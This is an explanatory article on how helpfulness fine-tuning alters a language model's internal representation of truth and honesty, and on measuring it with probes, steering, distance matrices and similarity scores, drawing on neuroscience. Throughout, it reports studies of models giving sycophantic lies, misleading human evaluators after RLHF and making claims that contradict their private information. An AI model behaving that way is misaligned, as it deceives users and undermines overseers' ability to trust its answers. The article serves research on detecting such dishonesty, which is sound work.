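# How fine-tuning for helpfulness changes a model's internal representation of honesty, and how to measure it

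## What is compared, and why might training for helpfulness affect honesty?

Developers make a chat assistant in two stages. They first train a neural network to predict text, which produces a language model that can continue any document. They then train that model to answer requests in ways people find helpful. The second stage changes both the text the model writes and the numbers the network computes to produce it. Researchers compare these numbers before and after the second stage to find out whether training for helpfulness alters how the model represents truth, falsehood and its own honesty. This matters for oversight, because a developer who could detect from these numbers that an answer contradicts what the model represents as true would not have to rely on the answer alone.

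### Activations and training stages

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. Each layer adds something to the activation from the layer below, and the network turns the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

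A base model has been trained only to predict text. Post-training means all training after that. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation commonly follows and pushes the model towards responses that people prefer, or that a reward model used in their place scores highly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. Raters compare two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt x. Developers fit a reward model r so that σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) matches the share of raters who prefer y, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then train the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the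 probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and gives answer i the score (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation, where rᵢ is the answer's reward, so training favours only answers with above-average reward. That reward may come from a reward model, another language model acting as judge, or an automatic check that the answer is correct.

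### Directions, probes and steering

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that a base model produced these four:

| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (4, 1) |
| Ice is frozen water (true) | (2, 3) |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | (1, 1) |
| Ice is frozen milk (false) | (−1, 3) |

The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (0, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (3, 0), the difference-in-means direction. Here it is a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements differ. The second number tracks the topic, and each topic appears once among the true statements and once among the false ones, so it cancels.

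A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold. Researchers can learn the weights from labelled examples or use the difference-in-means direction. In the example, the probe's score is effectively the first number, which is 4 and 2 for the true statements and 1 and −1 for the false ones. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. In the example, all four true–false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If "Paris is in Peru" had scored 3, one of the four pairs would have been in the wrong order and the AUROC would have been 0.75.

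If fine-tuning swaps the two numbers, so that the first holds the topic and the second holds truth, the truth direction changes from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, as they are here. A frozen probe, fitted before fine-tuning and not updated, still reads the first number, so its AUROC drops to 0.5. A refit probe, fitted anew on the fine-tuned model, has an AUROC of 1. The model still encodes truth, but a researcher who had only the frozen probe might well conclude that it no longer does.

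A probe shows that a property can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) extracted a difference-in-means direction for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and echo their beliefs, and added it at every token position of one layer. This raised a judge's sycophancy rating from 23 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale in the small open model SmolLM3 3B, but only from 27.2 to 28 in OLMo 3 7B.

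### Three things that "honesty" can mean

Papers on this subject use "honesty" for at least three properties. One is whether a statement is true, regardless of who makes it. Another is whether the model's answer contradicts what the model represents as true. A third is whether the model is acting as an honest speaker towards the user.

Researchers often take "what the model holds true" to mean the answer it gives to a neutrally worded question when nothing else in the prompt favours one reply. In the example used here, a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks the model to confirm it, except in the fourth row, where the user asks for a story about a con man instead.

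| What the model writes | True? | Contradicts what it holds true? | Honest with the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it is Canberra." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Yes, Sydney", when it gives Sydney to the neutral question too | No | No | Yes |
| "Yes, Sydney", when it gives Canberra to the neutral question | No | Yes | No |
| "Sydney is the capital", as the con man's line in the story | No | Yes | Yes |
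| "Sydney is Australia's largest and best-known city", and nothing more | Yes | No | No |

The third row is sycophantic lying, in which the model gives up an answer it otherwise holds in order to agree with the user. The last row is what writers on deception call paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

These differences affect what a probe can detect. A probe fitted on true and false statements would probably flag both the con man's line and the sycophantic lie, but it would not flag the paltering reply. It would probably not flag the honest mistake in the second row either, because it can detect a falsehood only if the network represents it as false. So a change in a truth direction after fine-tuning is evidence about the first column. Showing whether it is also evidence about the other two would take a separate test.

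### Why raters can reward dishonesty

Raters who do not know the right answer will choose the one that looks right, and those who share the user's mistake will think a correction is wrong. Training that maximises ratings can therefore reward agreement and persuasiveness whether or not the answer is correct.

In an early, broad test of this concern, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user said they weren't sure. When the user merely questioned its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To see whether human preferences were responsible, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then fitted a regression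 to predict which response the rater had picked. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses.

They also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the model scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. These results are close to a worst case, because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 samples. Some kinds of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning with this preference model, while using it to pick the best of several samples reduced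 others.

A model can please raters by sounding convincing as well as by agreeing with them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised correctness. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before RLHF and 65.1% after it. With a more general reward model, the figures were 46.7% and 70.2%, and for programs they were 29.6% and 47.9%. Evaluators might have done better with more than three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest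 tests, which is only a stand-in for human judgement. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models had the right answers to begin with, because a model that argues well for its own mistakes would produce the same results.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) closed part of that gap by controlling what the model was told. The model helped a customer choose among products, and private information in its prompt indicated that a feature the customer wanted was present or absent, or left the matter open. When the feature was absent, Llama-3-8b claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before RLHF for immediate user satisfaction and 67.9% afterwards. When the matter was left open, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

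Liang and colleagues then compared each claim with the model's belief, which they estimated from the probabilities it gave to the options of a multiple-choice question. Their index of indifference to truth is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 1 when a model's claims ignore its beliefs, and near 0 when the model reports its beliefs or systematically inverts them. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. They concluded that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the facts rather than confused about them. Of the behavioural results, this one comes closest to showing dishonesty as defined in the table's third column, although belief was estimated from the model's outputs, not its activations.

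*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when RLHF increases agreement with a false belief in one idealised case. It starts from the known result that the ideal outcome of RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(βr) and rescales, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Agreement therefore grows when agreeing responses have a higher average exp(βr) than correcting ones. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing response earns one unit more reward than every correction, and β is 1. Agreement rises to 40%. If the model started at 1%, agreement would rise to less than 3%, so the effect is small for a model that is already firm about a fact.

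Shapira and colleagues also measured how the direction of the effect depends on the reward. For each question with a built-in false belief, they used public reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Stronger selection by reward made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. RLHF can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the balance of the preference data.

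That balance varies considerably between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses in three sets of human comparisons and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set built to capture diverse values. Much of the margin came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on moral or interpersonal claims that the graders judged invalid, Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable response. Sharma and colleagues also found a preference for agreement in Anthropic's data, but the newer study shows that a good part of it is not a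 reward for flattery.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against an automated judge whose instructions stressed either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions stressed the value and 36.9% when they stressed its opposite. The researchers had picked these 20 values because a judge was likely to confuse them with agreement. With 20 random values, stressing the value sometimes led to more inappropriate agreement than stressing its opposite, and sometimes to less.

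### Is preference optimisation the culprit?

Imitation alone can do similar damage. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used SFT to train five existing assistants on examples rewritten to sound warmer while keeping their content. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 when the user stated a false belief. Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those versions made about as many errors as the original models, or fewer, which suggests that fine-tuning itself did not cause the increase. The warm models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, which suggests that they had not simply become less capable. Warmth is only one part of helpfulness, so the result may not apply to helpfulness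 training as a whole.

Yang and colleagues make the strongest case against attributing sycophancy to preference training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every released training checkpoint of three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). By the end of SFT, each model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it had after preference optimisation. The later stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In the test of social flattery, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after SFT, then hardly changed. On matters of opinion, even the base models sided with the user over 70% of the time. However, stronger assistants that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so human preferences may have influenced SFT indirectly. The models are also small. Still, any study that attributes the difference between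 a base model and a finished assistant to RLHF has to account for this result.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Suppose a model corrected false beliefs before fine-tuning and endorses them afterwards. At least three internal changes are consistent with this. The model may have lost the distinction between true and false statements, so that no probe can separate the activations they produce. The distinction may have moved, as in the swapped example above, perhaps without contributing to the change in behaviour. Or it may be intact, but the later layers that choose the words no longer use it. The remedy depends on which change occurred. A monitor reading the activations could still detect the lie in the third case, but not in the first, because the activations would no longer distinguish true statements from false ones.

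Failed probes are ambiguous in the same way. Wen and colleagues adapted a probing method that had detected bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model with an AUROC of 99.3%, but on their own RLHF-trained model it did little better than chance. The model may not have represented its wrong answers as wrong, or it may have done so along a direction that this probe could not find.

The comparison is also difficult because released assistants are trained for more than helpfulness. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the kinds of reward the company combines, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, and whether users like them. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,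 and OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

These aims can also interfere with each other. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, and found that the models trained for both often did worse than those trained for one. The difference between a base model and its assistant therefore combines the effects of training for helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and conversation, and separating them requires a design in which only the helpfulness training varies. Without that, a change can be attributed to the wrong part of training. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference optimisation had finished, in a stage of reinforcement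 learning that rewards answers a program can check.

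## How do neuroscientists measure what learning does to a neural code?

Neuroscientists who study learning have much the same problem. When a person or an animal practises a task, brain activity changes, but some of the change has nothing to do with the skill. Neuroscientists have general methods for comparing activity before and after practice, and in a few experiments they know exactly which changes affect behaviour.

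### Comparing responses by their distances

A brain recording gives one number for each channel, which may be a neuron, an electrode or a voxel (the small block of tissue that a scanner can resolve). The numbers for one stimulus form a vector, much like a model's activation. But the neurons in one brain have no exact counterparts in another, so researchers can't simply subtract one subject's vectors from another's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by measuring the distances between each subject's responses to different stimuli, then comparing those distances across subjects.

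*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) describes a method with three steps. Researchers first compute the distance between the neural responses to each pair of stimuli, which gives a distance matrix. They then compare that matrix with a second one, usually by correlation or cosine similarity across all the pairs, and finally test the result statistically. The second matrix may come from a theory, another species or the same subject after training. In an influential case described in *Representational maps in the brain*, researchers showed pictures of objects to people and monkeys, then compared brain scans of the people with recordings of single neurons in the monkeys.

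The four statements from the earlier example can serve as stimuli. The squared Euclidean distance between two activations is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers, so the squared distance between "Paris is in France", at (4, 1), and "Paris is in Peru", at (1, 1), is 3² + 0² = 9. The table gives all six squared distances before fine-tuning and after each of two imaginary changes. The first change swaps the two numbers in every activation. The second lowers the first number by 2 for the true statements only, which shrinks the gap between true and false statements from 3 to 1.

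| Pair of statements | Before | Numbers swapped | Gap shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris in France, Paris in Peru | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Ice is water, ice is milk | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Paris in France, ice is water | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Paris in Peru, ice is milk | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Paris in France, ice is milk | 29 | 29 | 13 |
| Paris in Peru, ice is water | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Correlation with "before" | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

RSA detects the shrunken gap but not the swap, even though the swap rotates the truth direction by 90 degrees and makes a frozen probe useless. A distance matrix contains information about how well some probe can recover a property, whatever direction carries it (decodability), but not about how closely the direction after training matches the one before (direction stability). This limitation is acceptable when comparing a person with a monkey, but less so when comparing two versions of one network,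 where the directions can also be compared.

The result also depends on the choice of distance, so two researchers using different distances could compare the same pair of models and disagree about whether anything had changed. According to workshop slides from MRC CBU (2014), a brain-research unit in Cambridge, Euclidean distance ignores shifts in the baseline, while correlation distance (one minus the correlation between two patterns) ignores differences in scale. If fine-tuning doubled every activation, squared Euclidean distances would quadruple and correlation distances would stay the same. If it instead added one fixed vector to every activation, Euclidean distances would stay the same and correlation distances would generally change.

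### Why noise inflates distances

Neurons respond a little differently each time a stimulus appears, and recording equipment adds further errors. This noise blurs the distances and also makes them too large on average, because squaring makes every error positive. If two stimuli produce identical true responses in a single channel, the true distance between them is 0. But if the measured difference is 2 in the first run of the experiment and −1 in the second, the average difference is 0.5 and the squared distance is 0.25.

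Diedrichsen and colleagues show that, with M independent runs, the expected estimate is the true squared distance plus v/M, where v is the variance of the measured difference in one run. If v were the same for every pair of stimuli, it would raise all the distances equally and would not change the correlation between matrices. But v is larger for stimuli with fewer usable trials, and smaller for pairs whose errors are correlated. To show the effect, they simulated four conditions containing only noise, with a correlation of 0.15 between the errors of neighbouring conditions, and tested which of two theories fit the data better. The theory that grouped conditions 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 won 76.8% of the time.

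Cross-validation removes the bias. Researchers multiply the difference measured in one run by the difference measured in another, instead of squaring a single difference. In the single-channel example, this gives 2 × (−1) = −2. The estimate can be negative, unlike a true squared distance. Errors in separate runs are independent, so their products average out to zero. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* explains that when the true distance is 0, the estimates scatter evenly around 0. In the noise-only simulation, the two theories won exactly the same number of times when compared using cross-validated distances.

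The most common version is the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, often shortened to "crossnobis":

d² = (x − y)ₐᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)ᵦ

Here x and y are the responses to two stimuli, a and b mark independent parts of the data, and Σ is the covariance of the noise across channels. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy channels and to errors shared by several channels. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared the main options on simulations and four sets of brain scans, and recommended this distance over both correlation distance and classifier accuracy. Classifiers did worse partly because they reduce each response to right or wrong, and partly because a shift of all the patterns between runs can push responses across a fixed boundary.

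Cross-validation makes distance estimates noisier because it discards the products of each run with itself, leaving fewer products to average. With two runs, the part of the estimate's variance that comes from noise alone is twice as large as without cross-validation, though this difference shrinks as runs are added. Cross-validation also can't correct errors that enter before the distance calculation. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) found in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the usual way of estimating response patterns from brain scans introduces false structure at this earlier stage.

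The formula can also measure stability over time. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* took a from one scanning session and b from another, so the distance between two fingers would be large only if the difference between their patterns persisted. A classifier could already tell the fingers apart almost perfectly, so its accuracy could not show a change in how distinct they were. In the swapped example, with Σ left out, the formula takes the dot product of the truth difference before fine-tuning, (3, 0), and the one after it, (0, 3), which is 0. Within each version of the model, the squared distance is 9. Together, these results show that the distinction has moved without weakening, which the distance matrix alone could not show.

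### What changes when monkeys learn

In most experiments, researchers don't know exactly how the recorded neurons produce behaviour, so they can't be sure which changes in neural activity matter. A brain–computer interface solves this by letting them choose how the recorded activity controls an output. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded 85 to 91 neural units in the motor cortex of two macaques and used a formula to convert the units' activity into the velocity of a cursor on a screen. The units tended to rise and fall together in characteristic ways, and about ten dimensions captured most of this shared variation. The researchers called the space formed by these dimensions the intrinsic manifold.

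Once a monkey could steer the cursor, the researchers changed the formula. Some new formulas still read activity within the manifold, so the monkey could succeed by using familiar combinations of activity for different movements. Others required combinations that the units did not normally produce. The monkeys largely regained control in the 42 sessions with the first kind of formula, but performance mostly stayed poor in the 54 sessions with the second. Both kinds were equally disruptive at first and called for similar changes in individual units, so initial difficulty does not explain the difference in learning.

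The same group later analysed 48 sessions from three monkeys to see how activity had reorganised within the manifold. The monkeys kept almost exactly the same set of patterns but used them for different intended movements, although new patterns suited to the new formula would have let them steer better. Pooling all the activity would have shown almost no change, even though the monkeys had clearly learned. The change appeared only after the researchers sorted the patterns by intended movement.

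These sessions lasted only an hour or two, which may be why the animals relied on their existing neural patterns. Bownds (2019) excerpts a longer study in which monkeys practised for several days and generated new patterns that gave them control of the cursor. Whether fine-tuning mostly reuses a language model's existing patterns has to be tested separately, but these experiments suggest that the answer could depend on the amount of training.

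In *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) studied what remains of learning after an animal returns to its old task. Three monkeys steered a cursor with a familiar formula, learned a new one, and then returned to the familiar one. The new formula had no influence on the cursor in the last stage, but the researchers could still apply it to the recorded activity and calculate how quickly it would have moved the cursor towards the target. They defined the memory trace as the increase in this speed from the first stage to the last.

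Across 344 targets in 43 sessions, the trace was positive on average, and it was larger where the monkey had learned more. In the monkey that learned least, it did not differ significantly from zero. The interface converted ten dimensions of neural activity into two dimensions of cursor velocity, so activity could change in many directions without affecting the cursor. Among the 218 targets with a positive trace, the trace lay mostly in those directions, although selecting only these targets exaggerates its size.

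This result makes it harder to dismiss a change in activity as a nuisance change, meaning one unrelated to the property under study. The trace made the monkeys' neural activity better suited to the other task, but someone who tested them only on the familiar task might have thought it irrelevant. Similarly, a shift in a model's activations that doesn't change its answers to neutral questions could still change its answers when a user pressures it.

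Losey and colleagues compare their trace with a finding by Sun and colleagues, who trained animals to reach against a sideways force. Activity before the movement shifted by about the same amount for every reach direction, and the shift persisted after the researchers removed the force. RSA with Euclidean distance would have missed this shift, because adding the same vector to every response leaves the distances between responses unchanged.

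### A test of earlier claims in people

Brain scans of people learning finger movements have given less consistent results, with studies reporting that activity rises, falls or moves between brain areas. Berlot, Popp and Diedrichsen (2020) tested many of these claims together in *A critical re-evaluation of fMRI signatures of motor sequence learning*, and publicly registered their hypotheses and design. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Twenty-six people practised six nine-press keyboard sequences for five weeks, and the time they took to complete a sequence fell from 3.2 seconds to 1.2. Each person had four scans, which covered both practised and unpractised sequences.

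During the first three scans a visual signal set the pace, so faster finger movements could not account for any difference in the brain. The primary motor cortex, where several earlier studies had reported more activity after training, showed no change in its average activity or patterns. Activity in premotor and parietal areas, which help to plan movement, fell more for practised sequences than for unpractised ones.

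The patterns for individual sequences also changed. In one parietal area, the estimated correlation between a sequence's patterns in weeks 1 and 2 was 0.37 for practised sequences and 0.6 to 0.7 for unpractised ones. Between weeks 2 and 5, the two groups no longer differed reliably. Noise lowers ordinary correlations, just as it raises ordinary distances, so Berlot and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates signal and noise separately.

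*Skill learning strengthens cortical representations of motor sequences* (Wiestler and Diedrichsen, 2013) had found that a classifier could tell practised sequences apart more reliably than unpractised ones, which suggested that learning should also move the patterns apart. At the fixed pace, Berlot and colleagues found no such growth in cross-validated distances. The code had reorganised, so direction stability was low, but decodability held steady. In the fourth scan, however, when people pressed the keys as fast as they could, the practised sequences did have more distinct patterns in premotor areas. Matching the behaviour had therefore removed a confound but also the conditions under which the effect appeared.

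### Drift and context

Neural patterns can change even when an animal learns nothing new and behaves as before. This change, called representational drift, is possible because many patterns of activity can produce the same movement, and it can make a decoder fail. Losey and colleagues considered whether drift could explain their memory trace. Drift should make activity better suited to the new formula in some sessions and worse suited in others, but they found that activity became better suited on average. This argues against drift as the source of the trace, though some drift may also have occurred.

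The patterns for unpractised finger sequences correlated at only 0.6 to 0.7 from one scan to the next, even after allowing for noise. Drift and people's general improvement on these sequences may each partly explain why they fell short of 1. Whatever the cause, the practised sequences' correlation of 0.37 should be compared with this range rather than with a perfect correlation.

Neural codes sometimes stay stable during learning. Kim, Daie and Li tracked the motor cortex of mice for much of their lives as they learned to lick in different directions in several task contexts. According to the abstract reproduced by Carboncopies (2025), a foundation that promotes brain emulation research, the learned actions remained stable in combination with context, which protected old memories from new learning.

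If the code for an action depends on context, a decoder fitted in one context may not work in another. To test for this, researchers measure cross-condition generalisation, which is how well a decoder fitted on some conditions performs on the others. A decoder can fail this test and still score perfectly on an ordinary one, which uses data from every condition for both fitting and testing.

Suppose the Paris statements still produce (4, 1) when true and (1, 1) when false, but the ice statements now produce (1, 4) when true and (1, 2) when false. Adding the two numbers gives 5 for both true statements and 2 and 3 for the false ones, so a probe fitted on all four can separate them. A probe fitted on the Paris statements alone uses only the first number, which is 1 for both ice statements, so it can't separate those. Truth is decodable in each topic, but fitting a probe on one topic doesn't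 find the direction that works for both. Researchers can run the same test with a neutral question as one condition and a user's false claim as the other.

### What carries over to language models

Some of the hardest problems in neuroscience don't arise with language models. Sadtler and colleagues recorded fewer than a hundred units from a cortex with vastly more neurons, whereas a researcher with access to a model's weights can record every number it computes. Fine-tuning also starts from the base model's weights and usually keeps its architecture, so each number at a given layer before training has a counterpart afterwards. Losey and colleagues had to argue that unstable recordings had not produced their result, but a model has no electrodes that could move. Even so, the swapped example shows that a number's meaning can change while its position stays the same.

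Researchers can also give both models exactly the same text, and each model's activations will be the same on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences, because frozen weights don't drift. Unlike in a brain–computer interface, nobody designs the rule that connects a middle layer to the output, but researchers can test parts of it by steering.

Exact replay removes measurement noise from the distance between two particular prompts, but not the error that comes from choosing the prompts. Suppose researchers want the distance between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones, in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. Let the real squared distance be 9, and let each number vary independently from statement to statement with a variance of 1. With 100 statements of each kind, the measured difference in each number has a variance of 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02.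 Over 4,096 numbers, that adds about 82 to the squared distance, so the researchers would expect to measure about 91 instead of 9.

If fine-tuning then made activations vary 20% more from statement to statement, without changing the average difference between true and false statements, the expected result would rise to about 107, which would look like a sharper distinction between truth and falsehood. Multiplying the difference from one set of statements by the difference from a separate set brings the expected result back to 9 in both models. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that this remedy works for any distance that multiplies a difference by itself.

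Cross-validation doesn't help with a flaw that the training and test sets share. For example, if the true statements in a dataset mention famous places and the false ones mention obscure places, every split of the data will contain that difference. Holding out whole topics or types of prompt is a better check, but the result still covers only the kinds of statement in the dataset.

Choosing a distance is harder for a model that returns the same activation every time, because Σ describes noise across repeated presentations in a brain and such a model has none. Researchers have to use something else, such as the variation among statements of the same kind, and decide whether to estimate it from the base model, the fine-tuned model or both. If they estimate it separately for each model, the measured distance can change because the weighting changed, even if the difference between activations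 for true and false statements stayed the same.

The finger-sequence study also suggests two controls. In place of an unpractised sequence, researchers can fine-tune a copy of the base model for the same number of steps on material unrelated to helpfulness, much as Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold-style models to compare with their warm ones. In place of the fixed pace, they can have both models read identical text, so that any difference in activations can't come from a difference in wording. But a model trained to please may differ most when it composes its own reply, so researchers also need to record activations while each model writes freely, much as Berlot and colleagues also let people press the keys at full speed.

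## What do measures of overall similarity register, and what do they miss?

Researchers often compare neural networks using a single similarity score instead of a matrix of distances. They run the same texts through both networks, collect the activations from one layer of each, and compute how similar the two sets are. The score reflects everything that varies between the texts, including topic, length and style, and honesty may account for very little of that variation. A base model and its assistant version could therefore score close to 1 even if post-training changed how the model represents honesty.

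### Three measures and what they leave out

Let X be a table of activations from the base model, with one row for each of n texts and one column for each of the d numbers in an activation. Let Y be the same table for the fine-tuned model. Researchers usually centre both tables first by subtracting each column's average from that column.

The most popular score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks:

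CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Equivalently, it is the cosine similarity between two matrices, one containing the dot products of every pair of rows in X and the other containing the same for Y. It is therefore closely related to comparing distance matrices.

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one table to fit the other as closely as possible:

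d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

Q can be any rotation or reflection. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent formula, d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗. Here ‖XᵀY‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main axes.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly:

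ρ₁ = max over w and v of corr(Xw, Yv)

It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. The usual score is the average of these correlations.

Each measure stays the same under some changes to Y:

| Change applied to every activation | CKA | Procrustes distance | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplication by one number | Same | Different, unless both tables are first rescaled to equal size | Same |
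| Any invertible linear map | Different | Different | Same |
| Addition of one fixed vector | Same | Same, if the tables are centred | Same |

An invertible linear map can stretch, squash and shear the space, provided that another linear map could undo it.

Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing two networks that started from different random weights. It makes less sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because their columns correspond. Klabunde and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to treat rotated representations as equivalent when the axes already have fixed meanings, as in word embeddings with an axis running from "bright" to "dark".

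In the earlier example, fine-tuning swaps the two numbers in every activation. Because both measures allow for a rotation, CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0, the same values they would have if nothing had changed. Without the rotation, the squared difference between the centred tables is 50, which is large given that the squared entries of each table add up to only 17. A researcher comparing two checkpoints of one model doesn't have to allow the rotation. Reporting the mismatch with and without it is more informative, since the difference between the two results is the part of the change that a rotation can explain.

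Centring also hides uniform shifts. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, all three similarity scores would stay the same. So would the AUROC of a frozen probe, because the probe's score for every text would move by the same amount. But the probe's threshold would now be in the wrong place, and a monitor using it could start flagging every text or none.

CCA ignores the most differences, because its score stays the same under any invertible linear map of the activations. The case for this is that the next layer could undo such a map, so it need not affect what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues object that the scale of a direction matters in practice, since training depends on it and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions. They also prove that any measure that ignores invertible linear maps is uninformative when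 an activation has at least as many numbers as there are texts. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 numbers per activation, every canonical correlation would normally be 1, even between two unrelated networks.

### A deleted dimension and an inflated one

Suppose that an activation has ten uncorrelated dimensions. Nine of them track topic and style and have a variance of 10. The tenth tracks honesty and has a variance of 1. Dividing XᵀX by the number of texts gives a matrix with these variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The number of texts cancels out of CKA, so the variances are all that matter:

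‖XᵀX‖ = √(9 × 10² + 1²) = √901 ≈ 30.02

Now let fine-tuning delete the honesty dimension and change nothing else. Then ‖YᵀY‖ = √(9 × 10²) = 30 and ‖YᵀX‖² = 9 × 10² = 900, so

CKA = 900 / (30.02 × 30) ≈ 0.9994

Let a different fine-tuning run keep the honesty dimension and raise the variance of one irrelevant dimension from 10 to 100. The values in that dimension grow by a factor of √10, so its entry in YᵀX is √(10 × 100), which contributes 1,000 when squared. The other terms are unchanged:

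‖YᵀX‖² = 1,000 + 8 × 10² + 1² = 1,801

‖YᵀY‖ = √(100² + 8 × 10² + 1²) = √10,801 ≈ 103.93

CKA = 1,801 / (30.02 × 103.93) ≈ 0.58

By overall similarity to the base model, the first model looks nearly identical even though it has lost its representation of honesty, while the second looks very different even though it has kept that representation.

The other two measures, Procrustes and CCA, can be put on the same scale. For Procrustes, the matching similarity score is ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ × ‖Y‖), known as normalised Bures similarity. For CCA, the deleted dimension counts as a correlation of 0.

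| Measure | Honesty deleted | Irrelevant variance raised |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9994 | 0.58 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.994 | 0.88 |
| Average canonical correlation | 0.9 | 1 |

These results differ because the measures weight the dimensions differently. CKA weights each dimension by its squared variance, so honesty gets 1/901 of the total weight. The Procrustes score weights each dimension by its variance, so honesty gets 1/91, and CCA weights all ten dimensions equally. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that disturbing one principal component (a direction of variation in the data) changes CKA quadratically with that component's variance and the Procrustes score linearly.

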